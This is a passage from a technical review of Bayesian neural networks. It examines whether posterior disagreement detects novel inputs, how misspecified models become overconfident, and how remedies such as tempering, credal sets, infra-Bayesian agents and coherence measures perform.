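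HMC did slightly better than the deep ensemble, so approximating the posterior more closely may have helped a little. It did far worse than the Mahalanobis detector on the easier task, which pairs a house number with a familiar photograph. HMC ranked about 12% of these pairs wrongly, compared with 0.9% for the detector. However, the HMC score was the confidence of the averaged prediction, which mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The table therefore shows how well the Bayesian average detects novelty, but it does not isolate the disagreement that premise 4 concerns.

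Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, measured disagreement separately and report more favourable results. They trained mean-field variational networks on at most 5,000 images, where one would expect a prior to help most. The table gives AUROCs averaged over four sets of novel images, for training sets of 5,000:

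| Score | Trained on digits | Trained on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, ordinary network | 0.794 | 0.905 |
| Entropy of the Bayesian average | 0.956 | 0.912 |
| Disagreement | 0.953 | 0.687 |

The Bayesian network scored much better on digits. The small difference in accuracy can hardly explain this, since the Bayesian network classified 97.9% of familiar digits correctly and the ordinary network 97.0%. But the ordinary network was trained by maximum likelihood, without a prior or an equivalent penalty on its weights, so some of the gain may come from regularisation, which a MAP solution would also have.

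On CIFAR-10, disagreement was a far worse detector than an ordinary network's entropy, and it scored only 0.564 on images of textures. The small gain from the Bayesian average must have come from better averaged probabilities. Raina and Schmah blame the simple Gaussian prior they used for CIFAR-10, since the digit networks had a more flexible mixture of two Gaussians. That explanation is untested, because the experiments also differed in architecture and the CIFAR-10 networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet.

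Results from simpler tests are often consistent with premise 4. In a toy regression, Toure and Stephens found that the spread of their factorised network's sampled predictions doubled beyond the training range, from 0.047 to 0.094. *Bayesian Topological Convolutional Neural Nets* (2025) blended pairs of handwritten digits in varying proportions and found the highest epistemic uncertainty near the even blend. But an even blend of a 3 and an 8 is both novel and ambiguous between two familiar classes, so this test does not separate the effect of novelty from that of ambiguity.

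### Uncertainty about the label

Li and colleagues have a more general objection, which is that a classifier's uncertainty concerns which of the known labels is right, while novelty concerns where the input came from. A network that separates cats from dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a dog if the aeroplane happens to have a feature that distinguishes dogs from cats. (Wilson, who had defended Bayesian neural networks against Gelada and Buckman, is one of the authors.)

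The team trained a ResNet-18 on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to separate dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of only 0.537. Sampling more weights may not help, because if every plausible network classifies cats by their fur and ears, they will all label a dog as a cat. None of the model's labels is correct for a dog, so premise 3 fails here too.

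Larger networks learn more features, which reduces this problem slowly. Li and colleagues measured the best that any detector could do with given features by training a linear classifier on both familiar images (ImageNet photographs) and novel ones (similar photographs of classes outside ImageNet). A real detector would not have the novel images to train on. Even with features from the largest network, a vision transformer pre-trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was more than 0.05 below a perfect score of 1.

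Their argument against epistemic uncertainty in particular is that, with unlimited familiar data, the posterior would collapse to a single solution and disagreement would vanish. Novel inputs would still exist, so they conclude that disagreement cannot measure novelty. To support this, they put a last-layer Laplace approximation on fixed ResNet-18 features and trained it to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the posterior narrowed and detection of novel inputs worsened, approaching that of the MAP solution.

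The argument is sound if familiar data eventually determine every weight that affects a prediction. They never do in the regression with two weights, where the posterior variance at (1, −1) stays at 2 however many observations arrive at (1, 1). D'Angelo and Henning likewise note that disagreement outside the region of the data may persist even with unlimited data. Li and colleagues trained only a linear layer on fixed features, which leaves far less undetermined than training a whole network would. Their experiment is good evidence that last-layer methods can get worse with more data, but weaker evidence about full posteriors.

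### Larger networks

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that disagreement often shrinks as the network gets larger, although one would expect it to grow, since more weights give more ways to fit the same data. They trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers, varying the width and the number of training images, and measured disagreement in ensembles of ten and in Monte Carlo dropout.

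For handwritten digits, disagreement on familiar test images fell with more data, as it should, but it also fell as the networks got wider. On CIFAR-10, it was low for wide networks with little training data, where it should have been highest. In ensembles of ResNet-18s, disagreement at first rose with more data and began to fall only after about a thousand training images. The wide networks still classified familiar images at least as accurately as the narrow ones, so a user watching accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

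The consequences for novelty detection were mixed. Networks trained on digits always disagreed more, on average, about pictures of clothing than about digits. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, the AUROC fell below 0.5 when wide networks had few training images and when narrow networks had many, meaning that they typically disagreed less about a house number than about a familiar photograph. Wide networks with plenty of data detected house numbers well, which also counts against a general rule that more training data makes disagreement a worse detector.

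*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) proposes an explanation that starts from ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles. Suppose that trained networks split evenly between the predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), which gives a disagreement of 0.368 nats, as in the earlier example. If we average the networks in random pairs, half of the pairs contain one network of each kind and predict (0.5, 0.5), so the disagreement between pairs is only 0.184 nats. Between groups of four it is 0.087, and it approaches zero as the groups grow, while the overall average stays at (0.5, 0.5). The networks still disagree, but comparing the groups' averages cannot detect disagreement within a group.

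Kirsch tested this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, arranged in groups of 1 to 12. Larger groups disagreed less with one another about house numbers, and their AUROC was modestly lower. Kirsch hypothesizes that one wide network behaves like such a group, because each layer averages over many partly redundant units.

To look for hidden disagreement in a single wide network trained on digits, Kirsch learned ten masks, each keeping a different subset of the network's weights. The ten resulting networks disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained ones. This is suggestive, but the masks were optimised to differ, so some of the disagreement may come from the procedure rather than the original network. Kirsch accepts that the result does not establish the mechanism.

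Disagreement can shrink without making detection worse. When Kirsch repeated the experiment on digits, disagreement fell on both familiar and novel images as the networks got wider, yet the AUROC for detecting clothing images improved slightly. The ranking of inputs held up, but the values were lower, so anyone who uses a fixed threshold of disagreement to refer cases to a human expert would have to choose a new one for a larger network.

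The shrinkage also cannot be a general property of Bayesian inference in large networks. The ReLU kernel in the two-observation example belongs to an infinitely wide network, and its exact posterior variance is 0.08 at the midpoint and 0.99 at $x = 3$. Fellaji and Pennerath studied ensembles and dropout, which may not match the posterior.

*Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi et al., 2026) provides direct evidence that the inference method matters. The paper found that uncertainty usually follows a power law, $N^\gamma$, in the number of training examples $N$. In simple models with enough data, the epistemic variance falls as $1/N$, so $\gamma = -1$. In deep networks, the exponent varied unpredictably with the architecture, the inference method and the training settings. It even had the wrong sign when dropout was combined with an optimiser that seeks flat regions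 of the loss, so epistemic uncertainty on CIFAR-10 rose with more data.

The effect of network size was just as variable. In ResNets with 12 million to 60 million weights, epistemic uncertainty rose with size under IVON but stayed flat under dropout. In vision transformers with dropout, it fell with size, with an exponent smaller than 0.2 in magnitude, so doubling the number of weights reduced it by less than 13%. Rosso and colleagues describe the ResNet comparison as preliminary and suggest that the flat result reflects the limitations of dropout.

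The rise with network size under IVON matches the theoretical expectation, but it may be an artifact of IVON's approximation. IVON fits a mean-field Gaussian, whose variance on familiar inputs can become more inflated as the number of weights grows. Nobody has a near-exact posterior for networks of this size to check the result against.

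## When the model class is wrong

In D'Angelo and Henning's two-function example, certainty far from the data was justified because one of the functions was true everywhere. Under Premise 3, some setting of a neural network's weights likewise matches the true process. If no setting does, Bayes' rule still produces a posterior that narrows as data accumulate.

Suppose that outcomes follow $x^2$ plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that the training inputs are uniform between −1 and 1. The modeller assumes a straight line, $a + bx$, and knows the noise level. The best line is flat, at a height of 1/3, because $x^2$ averages 1/3 over this range and is symmetric about zero. With $n$ observations and a vague prior, the posterior variance of the line's height at $x$ is about

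$$\frac{0.01}{n}\,(1 + 3x^2).$$

At $x = 3$ the true value is 9 and the line predicts about 1/3, an error of 8.67:

| Observations | Posterior standard deviation at $x = 3$ | Error in posterior standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.053 | 160 |
| 10,000 | 0.0053 | 1,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00053 | 16,000 |

More data makes the model more overconfident, because the error hardly changes while the posterior standard deviation falls tenfold with each hundredfold increase in data. The line is also wrong inside the training range. At $x = 0$, where the true value is 0, the model trained on 10,000 observations predicts 1/3 with a standard deviation of 0.001.

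### What the posterior narrows onto

Let $p_0$ be the true process, and compare two settings of the weights, $w$ and $w'$. As independent observations accumulate, the average log-likelihood ratio approaches a difference of KL divergences:

$$\frac{1}{n}\log\frac{p(D \mid w)}{p(D \mid w')} \;\to\; \mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_{w'}) - \mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_w).$$

The posterior odds for the closer setting therefore grow exponentially with $n$, even if both settings are far from the truth. For the straight lines, the divergence is the average squared gap between the line and $x^2$ over the training inputs, divided by 0.02. A flat line at 0.34 is worse than one at 1/3 by only 0.0022 nats per observation, but after 10,000 observations the odds against it are typically about 4 billion to one. Both lines are wrong by more than 8 at $x = 3$, but this doesn't affect the odds because no training input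 is near 3.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, worked out the shape of the posterior in this situation. They assumed a smooth model with a fixed number of parameters and a single closest setting $w^*$. The posterior then approaches a Gaussian,

$$\mathcal{N}\!\left(\hat w,\; \tfrac{1}{n}V^{-1}\right),$$

where $\hat w$ is the maximum-likelihood estimate and $V$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence at $w^*$. If someone repeated the experiment with new data, $\hat w$ would vary around $w^*$ with covariance

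$$\tfrac{1}{n}\,V^{-1} S\, V^{-1},$$

where $S$ is the covariance of the gradient of the log-likelihood for one observation. Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance. In a correct model $S$ equals $V$, so the two covariances agree, and a region with 95% of the posterior probability (a 95% credible set) contains $w^*$ in about 95% of repetitions. In a wrong model they generally differ, and the credible set has the wrong width.

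Credible intervals from a misspecified model can be too narrow or too wide. Kleijn and van der Vaart give the example of a model that fixes the variance at 1 when the real variance is $\sigma^2$. However much data there is, a 95% credible interval for the mean contains the true mean only 49% of the time if $\sigma = 3$, and more than 99.9% of the time if $\sigma = 0.5$.

In the straight-line example, the misfit acts like extra noise that the model does not account for. With 10,000 observations, the fitted height at $x = 3$ varies between data sets with a standard deviation of 0.020, almost four times the posterior standard deviation of 0.0053. The 95% credible interval contains the height of the best line only about 39% of the time. The sandwich covariance would correct this, but only by giving the right uncertainty about which line is best, and a standard deviation of 0.020 is still negligible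 beside an error of 8.67.

### When the model estimates the noise

A modeller who did not know the noise level would estimate it from the data. The residual variance is the sum of the true noise variance, 0.01, and the variance of $x^2$, 0.089. The estimated noise standard deviation therefore tends to 0.314 instead of 0.1, and the model's aleatoric uncertainty includes error from the curve it cannot express.

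This makes the model look much better on familiar data:

| | Noise fixed at 0.1 | Noise estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar outcomes inside the 95% interval | 38% | 96% |
| Epistemic standard deviation at $x = 3$ | 0.0053 | 0.017 |
| Total standard deviation at $x = 3$ | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Error at $x = 3$ | 8.67 | 8.67 |

When the noise is fixed, comparing the intervals with outcomes reveals the problem. The model passes this usual coverage check when the noise is estimated, even though its prediction at $x = 3$ is still wrong by 28 total standard deviations. The split between the two kinds of uncertainty is also misleading, because a better model would remove most of what this one counts as noise.

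### Why the posterior cannot report the failure

Bayes' rule compares members of the model class only with one another. Multiplying every member's likelihood by the same factor leaves the posterior unchanged, so the posterior does not show whether the best member fits well. In the version with known noise, the average squared residual is about 0.099, ten times the assumed noise variance. The posterior variance would be the same if the line fitted perfectly, because it depends only on the inputs, the number of observations and the assumed noise.

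The evidence, $p(D)$, does depend on how well the class fits, but judging whether its value is low requires another model. Suppose the modeller had also allowed quadratic curves. Each observation would favour the best quadratic over the best line by 4.4 nats on average, a factor of about 85. The data would overturn even prior odds of a million to one against quadratics within a few dozen observations. After 10,000 observations, the model would predict 9 at $x = 3$, with a standard deviation of 0.03. But if the prior probability of quadratics is zero, no amount of data can raise it.

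Sometimes the posterior never settles on a single answer, even a wrong one. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, considers a Bayesian who believes that a sequence of flips comes from a coin with a fixed, unknown bias. The sequence is actually one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. After 1,023 flips, the last 512 of which were tails, the posterior puts the probability of tails at 0.67, with a standard deviation of 0.015. The next 1,024 flips are all heads, which brings the estimate down to 0.33. The estimate keeps swinging between these values as the runs continue, so the posterior gets narrower on average while its predictions never improve.

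Averaging over models does not fix a wrong model class. In *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, Minka (2002) calls the Bayesian average "soft model selection", because with enough data it puts all its weight on a single hypothesis. In Minka's example, points in the plane belong to a class if they lie inside at least two of three overlapping circles, but each of the three hypotheses defines the class as the inside of a different circle. An equal vote among the hypotheses classifies every point correctly. The Bayesian average instead shifts its weight towards the circle that fits slightly better, so its accuracy falls as training data accumulate.

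Minka proposes applying Bayes' rule to a larger class that contains weighted combinations of the original hypotheses. This helps with the circles because a weighted vote among circles can produce classifications that no single circle can. It would not help with the straight lines, since any weighted average of lines is another line.

### Large networks

Unlike a straight line, a large enough neural network can approximate almost any continuous function, so within the training region its model class should contain a function very close to the truth. For example, a network could easily learn $x^2$ between −1 and 1.

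However, the approximation theorems cover only a bounded region. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, with finitely many bends along any line. If it matches $x^2$ closely up to $x = 1$ and has no bends beyond that point, it continues with a slope of about 2 and predicts about 5 at $x = 3$, where the true value is 9. Networks with bends further out may come closer, but they fit the training data no better, so the prior determines how much probability they get. No finite ReLU network follows $x^2$ indefinitely, so every network in the class is badly wrong far enough out.

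The likelihood can be wrong even when the function class is right. Suppose a laboratory takes 10,000 readings of a constant quantity in 100 sessions of 100 readings each. Every reading has its own error with a standard deviation of 0.1, and all readings in a session share a second error with the same standard deviation. A model that treats the readings as independent gives their average a standard deviation of 0.0014, but the correct value is 0.010. The model's 95% interval therefore contains the true quantity only about 22% of the time. A more flexible network would not fix this, because the mistake is the assumption of independence.

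Extra flexibility can do harm. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) simulated data whose true regression function is zero everywhere. Half the points had inputs between −1 and 1 and outcomes with Gaussian noise. The other half lay exactly at (0, 0), with no noise. The models were polynomials of different degrees, up to 50 in one experiment, each assuming the same noise level at every input. Constant noise was the only wrong assumption. The model class contained the true regression function, and the prior gave the simplest model substantial probability.

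In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment, the posterior moved to polynomials of higher and higher degree as the sample grew, and its predictions were poor. One would expect it to settle on the flat line, which is the closest member of the model class in KL divergence. The failure was caused by noiseless points that lay exactly on the right curve, because standard Bayesian inference worked well when the researchers removed them. With a single model of high but fixed dimension, the posterior eventually recovered, but it needed vastly more data than a correct model would.

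This happens because the prediction is an average over polynomials. When the curves agree at zero and differ elsewhere, the averaged predictive distribution is narrow at zero and wide elsewhere. This resembles the true pattern of noise better than any single member of the model class does, so the average can have a better log-likelihood than the best member while predicting the outcome's mean badly. Disagreement among the weights here represents noise, which makes it a poor measure of ignorance. These results do not contradict Kleijn and van der Vaart, whose theorem requires stronger conditions. Grünwald and van Ommen say further study is needed to determine whether the same thing happens with real data.

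*Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* looks at the opposite risk, that a very flexible network stays uncertain however much it learns. It restricts the hidden weights of a small network to a finite list of candidates, so the exact prediction is a mixture of Gaussians, one for each candidate. It then constructs candidates that fit the training data equally well, but their predictions on new inputs still differed. When the data set, the number of inputs and the width of the network grew in proportion, the variance of the averaged prediction rose.

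A network in that regime avoids the straight line's false certainty, but its uncertainty depends heavily on the prior. The result comes from candidates chosen to fit equally well, so a continuous Gaussian prior might behave differently. It also does not cover a network of fixed size given more and more data, which is closer to the straight line's situation.

### Checking the model against data

If the posterior cannot show that the model class is wrong, we need another way to find out. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that checking and revising models is crucial to good Bayesian practice but falls outside the theory of Bayesian updating. They say a statistician should treat a model as a hypothesis to test, and change it when it fails.

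A common test is the posterior predictive check, which simulates data sets from the fitted model and compares them with the real one. For the straight line with known noise, simulated data sets of 10,000 outcomes have an average squared residual of 0.0100, varying by only about 0.0001 between simulations. The real data have a value of 0.099, so the check clearly detects the misfit.

The version with estimated noise passes that check because its noise level is fitted to the residuals, but it fails others. For inputs between −0.3 and 0.3, the real outcomes average 0.30 below the line, while the averages of simulated outcomes stay within about 0.01 of it. Another check computes, for each real outcome, the probability the model gave to a result at or below it. If the model is right, these values are uniform between 0 and 1. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) studies a version that leaves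 each observation out of the fit before checking it, and shows that in a wrong model the values generally do not become uniform as data accumulate. In this example, half of the values fall below about 0.41, instead of the 0.5 expected if they were uniform.

Predictive checks are the most direct remedy for misfit in the training region, and they require no change to the inference. But they work only where outcomes have been observed. If the true relation were a straight line between −1 and 1 and curved only beyond that range, every check on data from within the range would pass, and the prediction at $x = 3$ would still be wrong.

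### Whether the posterior measures uncertainty at all

Melev and Kauermann (2025), in *Position: There Is No Free Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, reject the usual interpretation of the posterior. They start from the fact that the posterior maximises the evidence lower bound over all distributions on the weights. Maximising this bound does not require intervals to contain the truth at a stated rate. They conclude that the posterior is only a weighted ensemble, and that a 90% interval describes where 90% of the ensemble's outputs lie. To make the intervals describe outcomes, they adjust the widths until 90% of held-out outcomes fall inside.

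They tested this in linear regressions with 30 training observations and 20 coefficients drawn from a standard Gaussian, using 21 priors centred at values from −10 to 10. The ordinary 90% intervals never reached 90% coverage and fell to about 50% for the priors centred farthest from zero, while the adjusted intervals reached 90% for priors centred between −5 and 5. When they left a relevant variable out of the model, adjustment still worked if that variable's coefficient was 1. If it was 3, neither method reached 90%, although the adjusted intervals came closer.

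Most of the first experiment shows the effect of very bad priors rather than a flaw in Bayesian inference. For the prior centred at zero, exact intervals should on average contain at least 90% of outcomes, because that prior is wider than the distribution that produced the coefficients. The shortfall with this prior probably comes from the numerical approximation or the small number of repetitions (ten).

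A Bayesian can also accept the optimisation problem and reject the conclusion. The solution is the same distribution that conditioning on the data gives, so it keeps its meaning as a conditional probability even when written as an optimum. Jewson (2026) reports in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that statisticians have used the same optimisation problem to justify the posterior when the model is wrong, because the posterior is the best compromise between staying close to the prior and fitting the data. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* accepts that Bayesian uncertainty is subjective, so an action can be optimal given someone's beliefs even if those beliefs are false.

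The two sides therefore differ little in practice, since both agree that posterior probabilities need an external test before anyone relies on them as frequencies. Melev and Kauermann's adjustment provides such a test for inputs like those in the held-out set. For the straight line with known noise, it would widen the 95% interval to about 0.58 on either side of the prediction. That width is right on average for familiar inputs, but at $x = 3$ the interval would still miss by about 8.

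### Learning rates and other losses

Generalised Bayesian methods change the update. The simplest is tempering, where $1/T$ is called the learning rate $\eta$. When the model class is wrong, the usual aim is $\eta < 1$, which widens the posterior, whereas the cooling that often helps image classifiers narrows it.

Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes method chooses $\eta$ by how well the posterior predicts each observation from the earlier ones. In the polynomial example with 100 points, it selected about 0.4 and restored good predictions. When the model was correct, it did almost as well as standard Bayes. Learning $\eta$ by Bayes' rule did not work nearly as well, presumably because $\eta$ would then be chosen using the same wrong likelihood.

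Jewson notes that a single learning rate cannot in general correct the uncertainty of every parameter. In the straight-line example, the intercept needs $\eta = 1/10$ and the slope needs $\eta = 1/15$. Both values again correct only the uncertainty about the best line. With 10,000 observations, $\eta$ would have to be about 0.0000004 to make the posterior standard deviation as large as the error at $x = 3$, which would give the whole data set less weight than a hundredth of one observation.

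One can also replace the negative log-likelihood with another loss. The negative log-likelihood grows without limit as the probability a model gives to an observed outcome approaches zero, so a few outliers can greatly change which member of the model class is closest. A bounded loss makes the fit more robust. But multiplying a loss by 10 narrows the posterior without changing which member fits best, so the posterior's width isn't a usable measure of uncertainty until someone calibrates the scale of the loss.

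Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, instead aims directly at the quality of the model average. By Jensen's inequality, any distribution $q$ over the weights satisfies

$$-\log \mathbb{E}_q\big[p(y \mid x, w)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_q\big[-\log p(y \mid x, w)\big].$$

The left side is the loss of the averaged prediction, and the right side is the average loss of the members. The standard posterior targets the average loss, which is lowest when all the probability sits on the best single member. If that member is the truth, it also minimises the loss of the averaged prediction. When the model class is wrong, averaging a varied set of members can give a lower loss than the best single member. Masegosa's objective therefore subtracts a term that measures how much the members' predicted probabilities differ.

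With known noise and plenty of data, the ordinary posterior for the straight line has an expected loss of 3.56 nats on familiar inputs. Spreading the intercept around 1/3 with a standard deviation of 0.30 lowers the loss of the averaged prediction to 0.26 nats, although the average loss of the individual lines rises to 8.0. This spread compensates for the misfit between −1 and 1 and does not shrink with more data. It does not measure the misfit elsewhere, and is still only 0.30 at $x = 3$. With Grünwald and van Ommen's polynomials, too, a better log-likelihood can come with worse predictions of the mean.

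### Sets of distributions

Another response is to represent beliefs with a credal set, which is a convex set of probability distributions, instead of a single distribution. A prediction then becomes a range of probabilities. Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, where they argue that one distribution cannot fully express ignorance. For example, someone drawing from a standard deck gives the ace of spades a probability of 1/52, but someone whose deck may have missing or duplicate cards might give the same number with much less reason for it.

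Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, builds a classifier that makes such predictions by assigning belief to groups of classes as well as single classes. For example, it might put 0.6 on "cat", 0.3 on "cat or dog" and 0.1 on "cat, dog or truck". The probability of a cat then lies between 0.6 and 1, and that of a truck between 0 and 0.1. Ten classes form 1,013 groups of two or more, so the network uses only some of them.

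Manchingal and colleagues report that, when trained on CIFAR-10, models of this kind detected novel images better than Bayesian networks and ensembles, and had high accuracy and low calibration error. This is encouraging for the methods, but it does not show that they can detect when the model class is wrong. The networks learn the width of their ranges from familiar images, and the ranges cover only the known classes.

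The set's usefulness depends on which distributions it contains. A set of priors over straight lines would hardly help in the running example. Moving the prior mean of the slope from −10 to 10, with a prior variance of 1, changes the prediction at $x = 3$ by only 0.0002 after 10,000 observations. A more useful set contains every function whose second derivative stays between −2 and 2. Data between −1 and 1 fix the function's value at $x = 1$ as 1 and its slope there as 2, so its value at $x = 3$ can be anywhere from 1 to 9. That range just includes the true value, and more data from the training region would not narrow it. But the bound on the second derivative is an assumption, and a true function that curved more sharply beyond $x = 1$ would fall outside the range.

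Infra-Bayesianism develops this idea for agents that must act in a world too complex for their hypotheses to describe. Each hypothesis is a set of distributions that fixes some features of the world and leaves the rest open, and the agent chooses the action with the best worst-case expected payoff. Gelb gives the example of a bettor who faces two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. The opponent, who can predict both the answers and the bets, chooses which question to ask. A Bayesian who assumes that the bets do not influence the answers expects to gain $0.05 on average and accepts. But three-quarters of the time the Bayesian would get at least one question wrong, and the opponent then asks that one, so the Bayesian loses $0.475 on average. An infra-Bayesian whose set includes such opponents declines to bet.

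Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give guarantees for a learner of this kind. In each round the learner picks an option, and an adversary picks any outcome distribution that the true hypothesis allows. Regret is the shortfall from the best payoff that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee. For hypotheses that impose linear constraints on the average outcome, they give a polynomial-time algorithm whose total regret after $T$ rounds grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. Several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard. The guarantee still requires the class to contain a true hypothesis, but that hypothesis need only be a correct partial description, which is a much weaker assumption than premise 3.

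Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working agent of this type. In their main test, one of two options pays more often, but in risky worlds it also carries a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probability to being in a risky world and prepares for the worse case:

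| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior risk 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior risk 1% | 65% | 610 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior risk 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the disaster that a bad prior causes for the Bayesian agent, but its regret is about 100 times higher than the Bayesian agent's when the world is mostly safe. The Bayesian agent's hypotheses included the risky worlds, and with a good prior it did equally well, so the experiment tests a bad prior rather than a model class that excludes the truth. The infra-Bayesian agent also handles only finitely many outcomes and small sets of hypotheses, far from the scale of a neural network.

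## Decisions, sequential learning and language models

An agent that learns sequentially makes a prediction, acts on it, observes the outcome and updates. Its performance therefore depends on both the size of its uncertainty and how that uncertainty changes with new data. Benchmarks with fixed training and test sets barely test the second of these, so a method can do well on them and still update badly.

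### Updating in steps

Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whether the data arrive all at once or in batches, because the posterior from the first batch serves as the prior for the second:

$$p(w \mid D_1, D_2) \propto p(D_2 \mid w)\, p(w \mid D_1).$$

When an approximate method uses its posterior as the next prior, errors in that posterior become prior beliefs. In the regression with two weights, mean-field inference gave the difference between the weights a variance of 0.182 after ten observations, when the exact value was 2. Suppose ten more observations arrive at (1, −1), with outcomes that average 2. Given all twenty observations at once, mean-field inference is exact and predicts 1.90 at (1, −1). If it instead processes the second batch using its first posterior as the prior, it predicts only 1.29, because that prior's variance for the difference is far too small.

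The same approximation makes the network forget, because the approximate variance of the sum is about twice the exact value. One contradictory observation at (1, 1) therefore moves the prediction there 1.8 times as far as it should.

Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth (2025), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?*, looked for such failures in synthetic regression and classification of real images. Variational inference, the Laplace approximation, SWAG and SGLD all updated inconsistently and forgot old data when they learned sequentially. According to the paper's lay summary, the networks also sometimes behaved as if they had received new data when they had not. Pituk and colleagues accept that such networks may do well at static prediction, but warn about their use in active, continual and transfer learning.

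### Predicting one's own future predictions

*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) defines a procedure as coherent if its current prediction equals the average of the predictions it expects to make after updating. For example, suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.5 and is about to read a barometer that is equally likely to be high or low. The forecaster would give rain a probability of 0.2 after a high reading and 0.6 after a low one. These average 0.4 rather than 0.5, so the forecaster is not coherent. Exact Bayesian conditioning is always coherent.

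A bookmaker can exploit the mismatch. The forecaster pays 0.5 for a ticket that returns 1 if it rains, and takes a side bet that wins 0.2 if the reading is high and loses 0.2 if it is low. After the reading, the forecaster sells the ticket back for 0.2 if the reading was high or 0.6 if it was low. The forecaster considers each trade fair at the time but loses 0.1 overall, whichever reading comes up.

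Reason and colleagues compare methods using an incoherence ratio, which is the squared gap between the current prediction and the expected future prediction, divided by the variance of the future predictions around their average. The ratio is $0.1^2/0.2^2 = 0.25$ for the forecaster and zero for a coherent procedure. Estimating it requires only the procedure's predictions and updates, not a test set.

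They measured it on 1,000 small classification problems generated by random networks. Each method had 24 labelled points and had to choose one of ten batches of five further points to label. A common rule picks the batch that most reduces the entropy of the predictions, and it has two standard forms:

- The entropy form subtracts the average entropy after the update from the entropy of the current prediction.
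- The mutual-information form subtracts the same quantity from the entropy of the expected future prediction.

The two are identical for a coherent model. In the table, the added loss is how much worse the entropy form's choices turned out on average, and the last column is the KL divergence from the true probabilities before the update:

| Method | Incoherence ratio (median) | Decisions where the forms disagree | Added loss (nats) | Distance from the truth (nats) |
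|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayes | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0.171 |
| IVON | 0.006 | 28% | 0.008 | 0.366 |
| Laplace, Kronecker-factored | 0.007 | 40% | 0.010 | 0.310 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.010 | 80% | 0.025 | 0.362 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.018 | 52% | 0.020 | 0.406 |
| Laplace, full | 0.019 | 33% | 0.007 | 0.270 |
| Laplace, diagonal | 0.047 | 38% | 0.010 | 0.269 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.117 | 54% | 0.030 | 0.478 |

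Even for dropout, only about a tenth of the average squared change in a prediction is systematic. But competing batches often differ by little, so a small inconsistency can reverse the choice. The harm from a reversal depends mostly on accuracy. Across the eight approximate methods in the study, the harm from a disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with distance from the truth and only 0.24 with the incoherence ratio. The entropy form made the better choice in 37% to 49% of disagreements, depending on the method.

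So incoherence is common in these methods, and in this test it was rarely expensive. It can be much more expensive. Return to the regression with two weights after its first ten observations, and suppose the aim is to predict an outcome at (1, −1) with one more label. The information each candidate provides, in nats, is:

| Candidate | Exact Bayes | Mean-field, entropy form | Mean-field, mutual-information form |
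|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0.006 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0.294 | 0.006 | 0.186 |

Either label lowers the mean-field variance at (1, −1) from 0.182 to 0.167, so the entropy form scores the useful and useless labels equally. The mutual-information form scores them differently because it also includes how far the label would move the mean prediction, and mean-field inference computes the mean correctly.

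Reason and colleagues found the same contrast in a linear regression with 100 features. Over 100 acquisitions, mean-field inference with the entropy form had an average loss 0.270 nats higher than selection with the exact posterior. The excess was 0.156 nats for random selection and only 0.008 for mean-field inference with the mutual-information form. Changing the formula therefore removed nearly all the excess loss without improving the posterior. However, when the noise was low and the mean-field variances were badly wrong, the mutual-information form did no better than random selection. It is also hard to compute for most networks. A third form, based on the KL divergence from the current prediction, may serve as a substitute, since it disagreed with the mutual-information form on only 1% to 20% of decisions in the classification test.

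Coherence is not evidence that a model is right. The straight line fitted to $x^2$ is coherent because it updates by exact conditioning, yet it is fully confident in a prediction that is wrong by more than 8.

### Joint predictions and exploration

For exploration, a posterior must also provide joint predictions, which give probabilities for combinations of outcomes. Take two coins, one known to be fair and one that lands either always heads or always tails, with equal probability. For a single flip, both have a 0.5 chance of heads. For two flips, the fair coin gives each of the four sequences a probability of 0.25, while the other gives 0.5 to two heads and 0.5 to two tails. Someone who wants as many heads as possible in 100 flips should try the unknown coin first and keep it only if it lands heads, which yields about 75 heads on average instead of 50. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and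 colleagues, 2021) uses these coins to show that predictions for one outcome at a time cannot support such a plan.

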